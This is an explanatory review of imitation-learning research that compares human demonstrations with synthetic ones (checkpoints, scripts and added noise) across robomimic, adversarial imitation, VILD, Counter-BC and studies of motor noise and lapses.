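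The researchers also gave BCQ's action generator the same design and settings as plain cloning. When acting, the two methods then differed only in how they chose among generated actions. Cloning drew one at random, while BCQ took the one with the highest estimated value. On the skilled operator's Can data, cloning succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time and this version of BCQ only 32.0 per cent. On the six operators' data, the figures were 86.0 and 12.0 per cent. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore attribute the gap to BCQ's value estimates.

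Tuning choices, like the ranking, carried over poorly from checkpoint data to human data. The original BCQ has a component that adjusts each generated action towards a higher estimated value. It usually helped on checkpoint data, so a researcher who had only checkpoints would have kept it, but on the skilled operator's Can data it cut the success rate from 88.7 to 8.0 per cent. Mandlekar and colleagues tuned every method separately for each kind of data, so their main comparison leaves this component out for human data.

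### What half a second of memory adds

The benefit of memory also depended on the demonstrator.

| Data | Plain cloning | BC-RNN |
|---|---|---|
| Lift, checkpoints | 65.3% | 70.7% |
| Can, checkpoints | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| Can, two weakest operators | 56.7% | 92.0% |
| Can, six operators | 86.0% | 100% |
| Square, one skilled operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Square, six operators | 52.7% | 78.0% |
| Transport, two skilled operators | 17.3% | 71.3% |
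| Tool Hang, one skilled operator | 29.3% | 19.3% |

On Can, plain cloning did about equally well with checkpoint data and with data from the two weakest operators. Adding memory removed about a ninth of the failures with the checkpoint data and about four fifths with the operators' data. Memory helped most on Transport, a long task in which two arms pass a hammer between them. On Tool Hang, which involves assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it, memory did not help without camera images, but with them it raised success from 20.0 to 67.3 per cent.

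Mandlekar and colleagues explain these gains by saying that people are not Markovian. A demonstrator is Markovian if its current observation $o_t$ tells an observer as much about its next action as the whole history would:

$$P(a_t\mid o_t)=P(a_t\mid o_t,\,a_{t-1},\,o_{t-1},\dots).$$

A single checkpoint that chooses each action from the current observation alone always meets this condition. A person's next command may also depend on what they have just done and on the device in their hand.

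Pauses, for example, can make a policy cloned without memory fail completely even when the operator has made hardly any mistakes. Suppose an operator always stops above the can for eight steps and then lowers the gripper. Eight of the nine actions recorded at that position are "stay still", so a policy without memory that copies the most frequent action will hover forever. A policy with memory can detect that the arm has been still for eight steps and start to descend.

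However, BC-RNN's memory covers only ten steps, or at most half a second, since the arm takes 20 commands a second. That is long enough to show whether the gripper was rising or falling, but too short to include the operator fumbling the same grasp earlier in the run. The gains are good evidence that people's successive actions are correlated, but they don't show that one human mistake predicts another.

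Pooling several demonstrators can also make memory useful, even if each one is Markovian, because the last few actions give some indication of who is in control and so of what is likely to come next. This may explain why memory added 25 points on Square with six operators but only 5 with one. The 13 Can checkpoints are also such a pool, but recognising a checkpoint that always fails only helps a clone imitate its failures.

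### Slow people and failing checkpoints

Robomimic's weakest operators were mostly slow. On Can, a demonstration from the inexperienced pair lasted 304 steps on average, or about 15 seconds, compared with 143 steps for the experienced pair. BC-RNN trained on only the inexperienced pair's 100 demonstrations succeeded 92 per cent of the time. A weak checkpoint in the same benchmark typically fails to get the can into the bin.

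The weak operators also don't look like strong ones with noise added. In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) grouped similar states in the robomimic recordings and measured how much the operators' actions varied within each group. If lower skill meant more random error, this variance should rise as skill falls. Instead, on Square it was 0.099 for the adequate pair, 0.062 for the experienced pair and 0.061 for the inexperienced pair, and the order was the same on Can.

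On Square, the two inexperienced operators differed from the others partly in strategy. Belkhale and colleagues saw them grasp various parts of the nut instead of its handle. The researchers suspect that a measure taken one step at a time misses this kind of variation, so the low figure doesn't prove that these operators were consistent. Adding uniform or Gaussian noise to a skilled operator's commands would not make the arm reach for the wrong part of the nut.

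*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how many demonstrations from the inexperienced pair it takes to match a given number from the experienced pair. On Square, it took 1.55 times as many with robomimic's limit of 25 seconds per attempt, and 1.11 times as many when the limit was raised to 100 seconds.

Most of the apparent gap on Square arose because policies trained on the inexperienced pair's demonstrations took longer to finish. Policies trained on 100 of those demonstrations succeeded 35 per cent of the time within 25 seconds and 52 per cent within 100 seconds. For the experienced pair, the extra time raised success only from 55 to 57 per cent. More of the gap remained on Can, where the ratio of the experienced pair's success rate to the inexperienced pair's fell from 1.88 to 1.61. A researcher who matches a checkpoint to a human novice by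 success rate could therefore get quite a different match by changing the time limit.

More data may also reduce the harm from noise but not the harm from human inexperience. When Belkhale and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a scripted policy, it did much more harm with few recordings than with many, because random errors average out. Guo and colleagues did not find this pattern with the inexperienced operators. On Square at 25 seconds, the ratio seemed, if anything, to grow by 31 per cent between 12 and 100 demonstrations. That estimate is imprecise (95 per cent interval, 5 to 68 per cent), and the two studies differ in other ways.

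Mixing operators had a cost of its own. If each demonstration kept the value it had within its own group, an evenly mixed set would need $k$ times as many demonstrations as the experienced pair's, where

$$\frac1k=\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac1{1.55}\approx0.82,$$

so $k$ is about 1.22. It actually needed 13 per cent more than that. To match 40 demonstrations from the experienced pair, a team would have to collect about 55 mixed ones instead of the predicted 49. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds per attempt, policies trained on the mixture even did slightly worse than those trained only on the inexperienced pair, succeeding 47 per cent of the time instead of 52.

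This is a problem for stand-ins that differ only in their proportion of good behaviour, such as the demonstrators that Pan and colleagues made by mixing an early and a final checkpoint. Real operators differ in how they do the task, and a policy that copies several of them has to reconcile their habits. Even for the two experienced operators, Guo and colleagues found that with 40 demonstrations, policies that learned from one operator did better than a policy that learned from both.

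### Size, coverage and failed runs

The robomimic datasets differ in size as well as in who made them. The Can checkpoints produced 585,000 steps of data, while the six operators produced about 63,000 and the skilled operator about 23,000 (the number of demonstrations multiplied by their average length). BCQ has to estimate the value of every action it considers, so it may have needed more data than the people provided.

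Machine and human data also cover different actions. An agent early in training moves erratically, so its data include what happens when the arm misses the can or knocks it over. People steer the arm toward the can, so their recordings contain little about actions that nobody would choose. When a value function is trained on human recordings, its estimates for those actions are guesses, and BCQ picks the action with the highest estimate.

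Failed runs give offline reinforcement learning another advantage on the checkpoint data. Most of the Can checkpoints never succeeded, so plain cloning copies much useless behaviour, which BCQ can recognise from the missing reward. When all demonstrations succeed, the reward distinguishes actions only by how soon success followed. BCQ might therefore have won on the checkpoint data because of the failures, whether a program or a person produced them.

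Mandlekar and colleagues had a skilled operator record two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions on the Can task, one successful and one in which the arm threw the can out of reach. A method that used the reward should have separated them easily, but BCQ, which uses it, succeeded only 44.7 per cent of the time, compared with 64.0 per cent for plain cloning and 70.0 per cent for BC-RNN. IRIS, which combines memory with a value estimate, did best at 75.3 per cent.

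Failed runs alone did not put BCQ ahead on human data. But this dataset was small, and its failures were deliberate and all of one kind, so the test doesn't show how much size and coverage matter. A fairer comparison, which Robomimic does not include, would cut the checkpoint data to the size of the human data and match the share of successful runs.

Offline reinforcement learning doesn't always outperform behavioral cloning on poor data. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) compared cloning with IQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, on two sets of robot data in which 70 per cent of the trajectories were suboptimal. IQL scored higher on one set (36.6 against 30.5) and lower on the other (38.7 against 41.4).

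### Opening doors and hammering nails

The robomimic checkpoints were mostly very weak, so a critic could attribute the reversal to their lack of skill. The comparison by Orsini and colleagues is harder to dismiss this way because its machine demonstrators were strong. On the simulated hand's door task, the trained agent scored 2,882 and the human operator scored 796. On the hammer task, they scored 12,794 and 3,071.

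They studied adversarial imitation, the family of methods that includes GAIL and AIRL. Both base the agent's reward on $D$, the probability a second network (the discriminator) gives that a piece of behaviour came from the demonstrator, but they use different formulas:

$$r_{\text{GAIL}}=-\ln(1-D),\qquad r_{\text{AIRL}}=\ln D-\ln(1-D).$$

The researchers varied more than 50 such choices at random and trained over 500,000 agents on ten combinations of task and demonstrator, each with 11 demonstrations. Because they varied the choices all at once, their findings don't depend on one favourable configuration.

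| Choice | Machine demonstrations | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | AIRL's | GAIL's |
| What the discriminator receives | States and actions, on most tasks | States without actions |
| Best regularisation | Usually spectral normalisation | PUGAIL |
| Discriminator network | Size mattered little unless very small | Smaller, with slower learning |

Regularisation means any measure that stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. Spectral normalisation limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input. PUGAIL treats the agent's behaviour as a mixture of good and bad instead of labelling all of it bad. Regularisation helped more with human demonstrations, and Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator overfits more easily to a person's quirks than to a trained agent's.

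Their explanation for the reward is more mathematical. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's reward minimises the KL divergence between the agent's behaviour and the demonstrator's, which is infinite if the agent ever visits a state the demonstrator never does. GAIL's reward minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If an agent matches a human demonstrator 90 per cent of the time and spends the rest in states the person never entered, the KL divergence is infinite and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.04.

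A bounded penalty is useful when a perfect match is impossible, as it was here. The operator ended each demonstration when the task seemed complete, but the agent always had to continue for 200 steps, so it had to reproduce the movement at a different speed or do something extra at the end. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the difference in speed is also why the discriminator did better without the actions.

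On this account, part of the difference came from how the operator recorded the demonstrations and would have appeared even with a flawless operator. That part would probably shrink if the machine demonstrator could also stop at any point. Orsini and colleagues also mention pauses and dependence on earlier actions, which are more clearly human traits.

Good settings were also rarer with human data. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the best tenth of configurations in the main experiment finished training at 0.72 or higher with the machine's door demonstrations, and at 0.25 or higher with the human ones. For hammering, the thresholds were 1.08 and 0.46. However, the best agent trained on the human door demonstrations reached 3.73, a raw score of about 3,120, which is higher than the machine expert's. The human recordings therefore contained enough information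 to learn the task well, but few configurations produced agents that did so.

The machine demonstrators were strong, so a lack of skill in the programs doesn't explain why the human data looks different. A difference in skill may still play a part, since the person scored about a quarter as much as the program. Some of that gap arises because the reward is highest when the door is fully open, and an operator may stop a little earlier. The researchers also suspect that a few of the hammer demonstrations failed.

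### Fifty successes from a script, fifty from a person

A later experiment matched the demonstrators' success more closely. In *SynthDemo-RL*, Kingetsu, Kurihara and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on 29 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. One version learned from 50 human demonstrations per task and another from 50 synthetic ones. Both used the same network, training budget and source of starting positions, and every synthetic episode ended in success.

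The version trained on human demonstrations succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time. The version trained on synthetic demonstrations managed 56.7 per cent.

The synthetic demonstrations came from a script, not from a noisy policy or an early checkpoint. The script received the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, moved the arm through a planned series of points, and used a separate network to propose grasps. When it failed, a language model revised the plan for the next attempt. The researchers kept only the successful attempts. The result shows that a network can learn very different amounts from two sets of successful demonstrations. It doesn't show whether injected noise resembles human error, because nothing in this data was meant to imitate human mistakes.

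The script's motion was easy to tell apart from people's. The script pushed at least one command close to its limit in 15.8 per cent of the recorded steps, compared with 2.7 per cent for people, and its movements were jerkier. Kingetsu and colleagues then limited the script's speed and rotation to levels measured in people and regenerated the demonstrations for one group of ten tasks.

| Measure | Original script | Limited script | People |
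|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with a command near its limit | 15.8% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Jerk | 0.125 | 0.087 | 0.069 |
| Prediction error before training | 0.123 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Length in steps | 124 | 153 | 123 |
| Success after training | 55.3% | 60.2% | 97.8% |

The prediction error is that of the pretrained network before training on any of these demonstrations. It was lower for people's movements than for the original script's, so the human data may have had an initial advantage. Limiting the script removed that difference but narrowed the 42.5-point gap in success by only 4.9 points.

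Matching a few statistics of human movement was therefore not enough. Kingetsu and colleagues suggest that the shape of the path and the way the gripper holds an object may explain part of the remaining gap. On another group of tasks, much of the gap came from three box-shaped objects that were awkward to grasp from above, which was the only way the script grasped objects. Lack of variety is a less likely cause, because the script's paths for a given task varied about as much as people's.

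The gap nearly vanished when the researchers trained the network further with a reward for success. The version that started from synthetic demonstrations reached 96.0 per cent, and the one that started from human demonstrations reached 97.4. During this training, the first version's vertical movements became less like a person's. The synthetic demonstrations were therefore a good starting point for further training, even though they worked poorly when the network only copied them. Measuring only the final result would have hidden most of the difference between synthetic and human demonstrations.

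### Building human habits into a script

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, treat the shortcomings of machine data as a design problem. They argue that existing synthetic datasets, including robomimic's checkpoints, don't consistently reproduce effects that researchers report with human demonstrations. In their view, scripts and trained agents vary their actions too independently from one moment to the next, use too few strategies, and rely on Gaussian noise for variety.

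The researchers' own script moves the arm along smooth random curves and varies its speed, grasp and strategy from run to run. It occasionally makes mistakes and recovers from them. On two tasks, a policy trained on this data failed almost completely when it chose a new action at every step, while one that committed to 25 actions at a time (half a second of movement) did much better. The researchers generated new demonstrations continuously during training, so a shortage of data did not cause the failure.

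Park and Levine say this advantage is often smaller on earlier synthetic data than on human data. If so, this is another case where the demonstrator affects which method looks better. The cause is unsettled. Choosing a new action at every step may let small errors build up faster, or the demonstrator's actions may depend on the past, as Mandlekar and colleagues propose for people.

This kind of stand-in is more promising than a noisy expert, because the researchers chose its properties to resemble human recordings and checked that it reproduced known effects. Those checks covered the effects on learning and the overall spread of actions, but not whether its mistakes happen where a person's would.

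### Choosing a method without human data

An engineer who had only the Can checkpoints would pick BCQ, which had a success rate of 62.7 per cent on the six operators' data, where BC-RNN reached 100 per cent. On Lift, the same procedure would pick IRIS and lose nothing. Choosing a method from synthetic data can therefore lower the success rate on human data, and the engineer can't tell from the synthetic scores whether it will.

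A modest amount of human data would reveal the problem. On Lift and Can, BC-RNN still reached success rates of 75 to 100 per cent with a fifth of the human demonstrations, or 40 to 60 recordings. Using a simulator seems to be less of a problem than using a machine demonstrator, at least on easy tasks. Mandlekar and colleagues tuned settings on human data in simulation, then used them unchanged to train policies on human demonstrations from a real arm. The policies succeeded in 96.7 per cent of attempts on Lift and 73.3 per cent on Can, but only 3.3 per cent on Tool Hang.

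All of these results concern how well a policy performs the task. Robomimic gave its offline methods the true reward, so BCQ's failure shows that a learner can have that reward and still misjudge the actions in human data. Orsini and colleagues trained agents on an inferred reward but judged that reward by how well the agents performed, not by whether it matched the operator's goal.

The slow operators raise a problem for reward inference that success rates don't show. Someone who takes 15 seconds to move a can may be unskilled, or may care about not dropping it. A learner that assumes near-optimal behaviour will give the second explanation more weight and could infer a reward for moving slowly. A checkpoint that never reaches the bin would mislead the same learner differently, perhaps by suggesting that the can doesn't matter. Robomimic's true reward is known for both kinds of data, so researchers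 could run T-REX or a Boltzmann-based learner on each and compare the inferred rewards. None of these studies did.

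## Steering and reaching: added noise compared with human motor error and lapses

Experimenters usually imitate an operator's imprecise steering by adding a random number to each command from a competent policy. But human errors also depend on which movement the person attempts, and lapses of attention may come in runs.

### Independent errors, drift and bias

If $a^*_t$ is the command the policy intends at step $t$, the noisy demonstrator sends

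$$a_t=a^*_t+e_t.$$

Uniform noise draws $e_t$ from between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$ with equal probability. Gaussian noise draws it from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, so most errors are small but a few are large. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* tests both, along with a version of epsilon-greedy noise that leaves the command unchanged with probability $1-\sigma$ and otherwise adds uniform noise of up to $\sigma$.

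Comparing the three types of noise at the same $\sigma$ also means comparing different amounts of noise. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, the root-mean-square error, a standard measure of typical size, is 0.50 for Gaussian noise, 0.29 for uniform noise and 0.20 for the epsilon-greedy version.

All three draw a fresh error at every step. Noise that is correlated over time carries part of the last error forward:

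$$e_{t+1}=\rho\,e_t+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sigma z_t,$$

where $z_t$ is a new Gaussian draw with standard deviation 1. The square root keeps the typical error at $\sigma$ whatever the value of $\rho$. When $\rho$ is 0 the errors are independent, and when it is 1 the first error repeats for ever as a constant bias.

Suppose each error of 0.1 pushes a car 0.1 off course. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical drift after 100 steps is $0.1\times\sqrt{100}$, or 1, while a constant bias adds up to $0.1\times100$, or 10. A driver who sees the drift will steer back, so the last column of the table assumes the driver removes a tenth of the drift at every step.

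| Errors of typical size 0.1 | Drift after 100 steps, no correction | Drift after 100 steps, with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Correlated, $\rho=0.9$ | 4.1 | 0.71 |
| Constant bias | 10 | 1.0 |

Steering back reduces the difference between independent noise and a bias from tenfold to about fourfold. But people can only correct a drift they notice. A driver who misjudges the width of the car, for example, will hold the wrong line indefinitely.

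### Human noise grows with effort

In 1998 Harris and Wolpert proposed a theory of movement based on signal-dependent noise, which grows with the size of the command the brain sends to the muscles. In this theory, gentle movements are more precise than forceful ones. *Neural Control Adaptation to Motor Noise Manipulation* explains that people should therefore keep their motor commands small to limit variability.

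Direct evidence for the assumption was still limited in 2012, when *Optimal Control of Saccades by Spatial-Temporal Activity Patterns* looked for signal-dependent noise in monkeys' brain cells during saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make between targets. *Speed-accuracy tradeoffs influence the main sequence of saccadic eye movements* notes that researchers have since found such noise in these brain cells and in the units that drive muscles, and that noise of constant size may matter too.

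The two kinds of noise favour opposite ways of moving. Suppose a hand covers a distance of 1 with $n$ equal commands, each with an independent error. If the typical error is a tenth of the command, the error at the end is

$$\frac{0.1}{n}\times\sqrt n=\frac{0.1}{\sqrt n},$$

so four small commands end up twice as accurate as one large one. If each command instead carries a fixed error of 0.05, the final error is $0.05\sqrt n$, and four commands are half as accurate as one.

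People used to their own motor noise can slow down near an obstacle to allow for it. A policy trained without noise doesn't learn to make this allowance, and adding noise after training doesn't change that. The resulting demonstrator follows a route suited to perfect control, even though its movements are imprecise.

People can also adjust how much their movements vary. When a task demands accuracy, they tense opposing muscles together, which stiffens the limb and can reduce its variability. The same motor command may produce less error when someone threads a needle than when they wave, and a rule that sets noise only by the size of the command would not include this difference.

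Some of the variability arises before the movement starts. *High-fidelity musculoskeletal modeling* argues that variability in planning helps explain why people reach more slowly for small targets, and reports that brain recordings from monkeys are consistent with this. An error in the plan can affect the whole reach, so the errors at successive steps would be correlated. Even independent errors in the commands produce a smooth deviation, because the limb's mass turns them into gradual changes in position. *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory* uses this difference in timing to separate noise in the planned path from noise in the commands.

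### VILD and ten noisy robots

Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Imitation Learning with Diverse-quality Demonstrations*, proposed a method called VILD that estimates the reward and the quality of each demonstrator together. VILD assumes that everyone intends the optimal action $a$, but that demonstrator $k$ executes a different action $u$, drawn from a Gaussian centred on $a$:

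$$u\sim\mathcal N(a,\,C_k).$$

The covariance $C_k$ describes the size of that demonstrator's noise, and it is the only way in which demonstrators can differ.

VILD works out what a demonstrator probably meant by weighing the estimated reward against the distance from the recorded action. With a single action dimension and noise variance $c$, the most likely intention maximises

$$r(a)-\frac{(u-a)^2}{2c}.$$

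Suppose the estimated reward is $-a^2/2$, which is highest at 0, and the recorded action is 1. For a skilled demonstrator with a variance of 0.01, VILD's inferred intention is 0.99, almost the same as the recorded action. For a poor demonstrator with a variance of 1, it is 0.5. VILD also uses importance sampling to learn the reward mainly from demonstrators with low estimated noise.

A person who always steers 0.3 too far to the left does not fit this model, because the Gaussian is centred on the correct action. VILD can either treat the habit as a high level of random noise or learn a reward that favours steering left.

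For the main tests, the researchers trained a policy on each of four simulated walking or running robots and made ten demonstrators by adding Gaussian noise, with $\sigma_k$ from 0.01 to 1. They also made a second set whose noise depended on time and on the size of the command, to imitate human motor control. Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019), in *VILD*, an earlier version of the paper, give the formula:

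$$u_t\sim\mathcal N\!\left(a_t,\ \operatorname{diag}\!\left(b_k(t)\,\frac{\lVert a_t\rVert_1}{d}\right)\right).$$

The fraction is the average size of the command across the robot's $d$ joint controls. The factor $b_k(t)$ comes from an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard source of time-correlated noise. The researchers ran this process backwards so that the noise grew during a run.

This is closer to human movement than plain Gaussian noise, but not very close. The formula makes the variance proportional to the command, so doubling the command raises the typical error by only 41 per cent, whereas an error proportional to the command would double. More importantly, the time-correlated process sets only how large the errors tend to be. Their direction is drawn independently at every step, so the noise never pushes steadily to one side as a bias would.

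The second kind of noise also lowered the demonstrator's score much more. With $\sigma_k$ at 0.25, the Walker2d demonstrator scored 4,362 under plain noise and 644 under the changing noise, so the two datasets differ in quality as well as in type of error.

### Whether the order of methods held

The full final scores are in the earlier version of the paper. InfoGAIL, one of the methods compared, is a variant of GAIL that learns several styles of behaviour and switches between them according to an extra input called the context. Its final scores are averages over the contexts.

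| Task and noise | VILD | VILD without importance sampling | AIRL | GAIL | Maximum entropy IRL | InfoGAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, plain | 4,559 | 1,848 | 341 | 551 | 1,192 | 1,244 |
| HalfCheetah, changing | 4,394 | 1,159 | −304 | 318 | 177 | 2,664 |
| Ant, plain | 3,719 | 1,426 | 1,417 | 209 | 731 | 675 |
| Ant, changing | 3,396 | 1,072 | 1,357 | 97 | 775 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d, plain | 3,470 | 2,132 | 1,534 | 1,410 | 1,795 | 1,668 |
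| Walker2d, changing | 3,115 | 1,244 | 578 | 834 | 752 | 1,041 |
| Humanoid, plain | 3,781 | 4,840 | 4,274 | 284 | 3,038 | 4,047 |
| Humanoid, changing | 4,600 | 3,610 | 4,212 | 203 | 4,132 | 3,962 |

VILD came first in seven of the eight rows, but the order of the other methods depended on the noise. The version of VILD without importance sampling came first or second in every task under plain noise. Under the changing noise, it kept second place only on Walker2d and fell from first to fifth on Humanoid.

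The earlier paper attributes the weaker results without importance sampling to a wrong noise model, since VILD gives each demonstrator one fixed noise level. The 2020 paper describes both kinds of noise as cases where VILD's Gaussian model is correct. The earlier description is more accurate because, although the errors are Gaussian at each step, no single covariance can match noise that changes with the command and over time.

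In a further test, on Lunar Lander, the researchers randomly changed the parameters of a good policy instead of its actions. If the changes stay fixed during a run, the demonstrator behaves consistently, as a checkpoint does. VILD with importance sampling still beat GAIL and InfoGAIL, and VILD without it did less well.

For human data, Tangkaratt and colleagues used crowd-sourced recordings of people steering a simulated robot arm in assembly tasks. They cut each recording at the moment the arm touched the object, which left a reaching task with about 5,000 state-action pairs.

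VILD again did best or tied for best. It clearly beat every other method except InfoGAIL with its best context, which learned faster and reached a similar score but was unstable. Choosing that context also requires the true reward, which a learner would not normally have.

The lower rankings changed again. Without importance sampling, VILD did not beat ordinary InfoGAIL or VAIL, a close relative of GAIL. On the simulated robots, this simpler version of VILD had beaten GAIL in all eight rows, and VAIL had performed about as well as GAIL. Results from either kind of added noise would have misled someone choosing between VAIL and the simpler VILD.

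However, the task changed from walking to reaching when the demonstrators changed, so the reversal may have little to do with human error. Cutting the recordings at first contact also removed the grasping and assembly, where people probably make their most complicated mistakes. VILD also used a different reward function in this test, chosen because it improved the results. Its success on human data is encouraging, but it comes from one fairly easy task.

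Two members of the team soon proposed a method without the Gaussian assumption. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, call that assumption strict and instead assume that more than half of the data comes from an expert policy. Their assumption would not hold for a group of people who mostly share the same bad habit.

### Similar rewards at an intersection

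*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* compares synthetic and human demonstrators on the same tasks. Its method, Counter-BC, assumes that the action a person intended lies within some radius of the recorded action. It trains a policy to choose confidently within that radius instead of copying every recorded action exactly. If people in nearly the same situation steer by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 and the radius is 0.4, any action between 0.2 and 0.7 is within the radius of all three.

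This smooths out disagreement, but it can't reliably remove a mistake that everyone makes. If the right action is 0.5 and everyone steers by 0.8, the right action is within the radius, but those recordings don't train the policy to prefer it.

In the Intersection task, the demonstrator drives one of two cars across a junction in 20 steps while the other car reacts. Twenty students each did the task 50 times. Their average reward was 12.3, compared with 13.1 for the synthetic demonstrators.

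Drivers who make different kinds of steering errors can also earn similar rewards. Suppose the penalty at each step is the square of the steering error. Over a 20-step crossing, a driver with independent errors of typical size 0.1 loses about $20\times0.1^2=0.2$, the same as a driver who always steers 0.1 too far to the left. Averaging the steering over 25 recordings reduces the first driver's loss to 0.008 but leaves the second driver's at 0.2.

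The researchers compared Counter-BC with plain cloning, BC-RNN, a simplified version of ILEED, and BCND, which favours the most common action in each state. Counter-BC earned the highest reward on average with both human and synthetic demonstrators, although BCND sometimes did better under epsilon-greedy noise. The researchers expected this exception because an epsilon-greedy demonstrator's most common action is the best one. BCND lost that advantage with human demonstrators, so an experimenter who had tested only epsilon-greedy noise could have overrated BCND.

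Counter-BC therefore performed best across most of the sources, but the runner-up varied with the task. Its smallest lead on each task was 8 per cent over BC-RNN on Intersection, 38 per cent over BCND on Cartpole, and 11 per cent over BCND on robomimic's Can task, which had only human data. The simplified ILEED was at a disadvantage throughout because the researchers had removed the record of who gave each demonstration, which the full method requires.

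The way they prepared the human data also made it more like added noise. They pooled the recordings of all 20 people and trained each method on a random sample of individual steps. The Intersection pool holds 20,000 steps and a typical sample was 400, so the step after a sampled one is itself in the sample only about 2 per cent of the time. This reduces a spell of bad driving to a few scattered errors, which a learner can hardly tell from independent ones. The sample still contains biases that people share and errors that depend on the situation, so this is a fair test of structure and state dependence but a weak test of correlation between errors over time.

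The students also steered a real robot arm to hit an air hockey puck. Counter-BC's policy hit the puck significantly more often than the policies from plain cloning, BCND and the simplified ILEED. This is good evidence that the method helps with human demonstrations, but it doesn't show whether the added noise is realistic, because air hockey had no synthetic demonstrators.

### Lapses that come in runs

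Psychologists call a mistake a lapse when someone gets an easy question wrong although the evidence was clear. The classic model gives lapses a fixed probability. If $x$ describes the stimulus and $w$ how strongly it influences the choice, the chance of answering "right" instead of "left" is

$$P(\text{right})=\gamma_R+(1-\gamma_R-\gamma_L)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}},$$

where $\gamma_R$ and $\gamma_L$ are the chances of lapsing to each side. When the two are equal, this is epsilon-greedy noise with epsilon equal to $\gamma_R+\gamma_L$, added to a policy that is already slightly random.

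In *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested whether lapses are independent. They used a hidden Markov model, in which the animal is in one of several unobserved states, each with its own rule for choosing. The model learns the probability of moving from each state to every other. The classic model is the special case with two states in which the chance of lapsing next does not depend on whether the animal has just lapsed.

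The main data came from 37 mice that turned a wheel to show which side of a screen a striped pattern was on. A three-state model predicted every mouse's choices better than the classic model did. Most mice had an engaged state, in which they followed the pattern, and two biased states, in which they favoured the left or the right.

One mouse described in detail was right in 80 per cent of 5,040 trials. It was engaged 69 per cent of the time, and was right in 90 per cent of trials when engaged and about 60 per cent in either biased state. Its chance of staying in the same state from one trial to the next was between 0.94 and 0.98, which implies average spells of about 17 to 50 trials. If each trial had carried an independent 31 per cent chance of a biased state, biased spells would have lasted 1.4 trials on average.

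This mouse is therefore more likely to make a mistake if it has just made one. Its overall error rate is about 20 per cent. After a mistake, the chance that it is in a biased state rises from 31 to 65 per cent. If that state lasts until the next trial, the chance of a second mistake is about 30 per cent, even when the next pattern is no harder to see. With a constant epsilon, the chance would stay at 20 per cent.

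Later work suggests that the switches are not entirely random either. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* studied 123 mice and found that recent choices, patterns and rewards helped predict them. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* links changes in performance to how alert the mouse is.

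Ashwood and colleagues also analysed one dataset of human decisions and report that people, too, alternated between strategies that lasted for many trials. This supports the idea that people's lapses cluster. But every figure above comes from mice, so we can't infer from them how often people lapse or for how long. Mice lapse surprisingly often, in up to 10 to 20 per cent of trials in some experiments. The tasks also involved separate choices on a screen, so they don't show directly how attention fails during continuous steering.

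If lapses cluster in human demonstrations, a learner could benefit from discarding the bad stretches. Keeping only this mouse's engaged trials would cut the error rate from 20 to 10 per cent. With a constant epsilon, every stretch is equally bad on average, so a test with that noise would make such a filter look useless.

### The case for simple noise

One argument for added noise, as for simulated teachers, is that it isolates one factor at a time. BCND's success with epsilon-greedy noise is easy to explain because the experimenters knew exactly what the errors were. Tangkaratt and colleagues could compare VILD's estimates of each demonstrator's noise with the true values, and found the estimates quite accurate except for the worst demonstrators. They could not make this comparison for crowd workers, whose true noise levels are unknown.

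Both teams also tested their methods with people, and some of what they had learned from noise carried over. Counter-BC's radius of 0.4, chosen from an artificial example with uniform noise, worked well with human demonstrations. In robomimic, by contrast, settings tuned on checkpoints often failed on data from human operators.

The defence covers only the factors that the experimenters vary. Both teams varied the size and distribution of the errors, and the VILD team also let the size change with time and effort. Neither team kept the size fixed and varied only how long an error persists. This experiment would be easy with the formula for correlated noise, because raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.9 leaves the typical error at each step unchanged but makes the uncorrected drift after 100 steps about four times as large.
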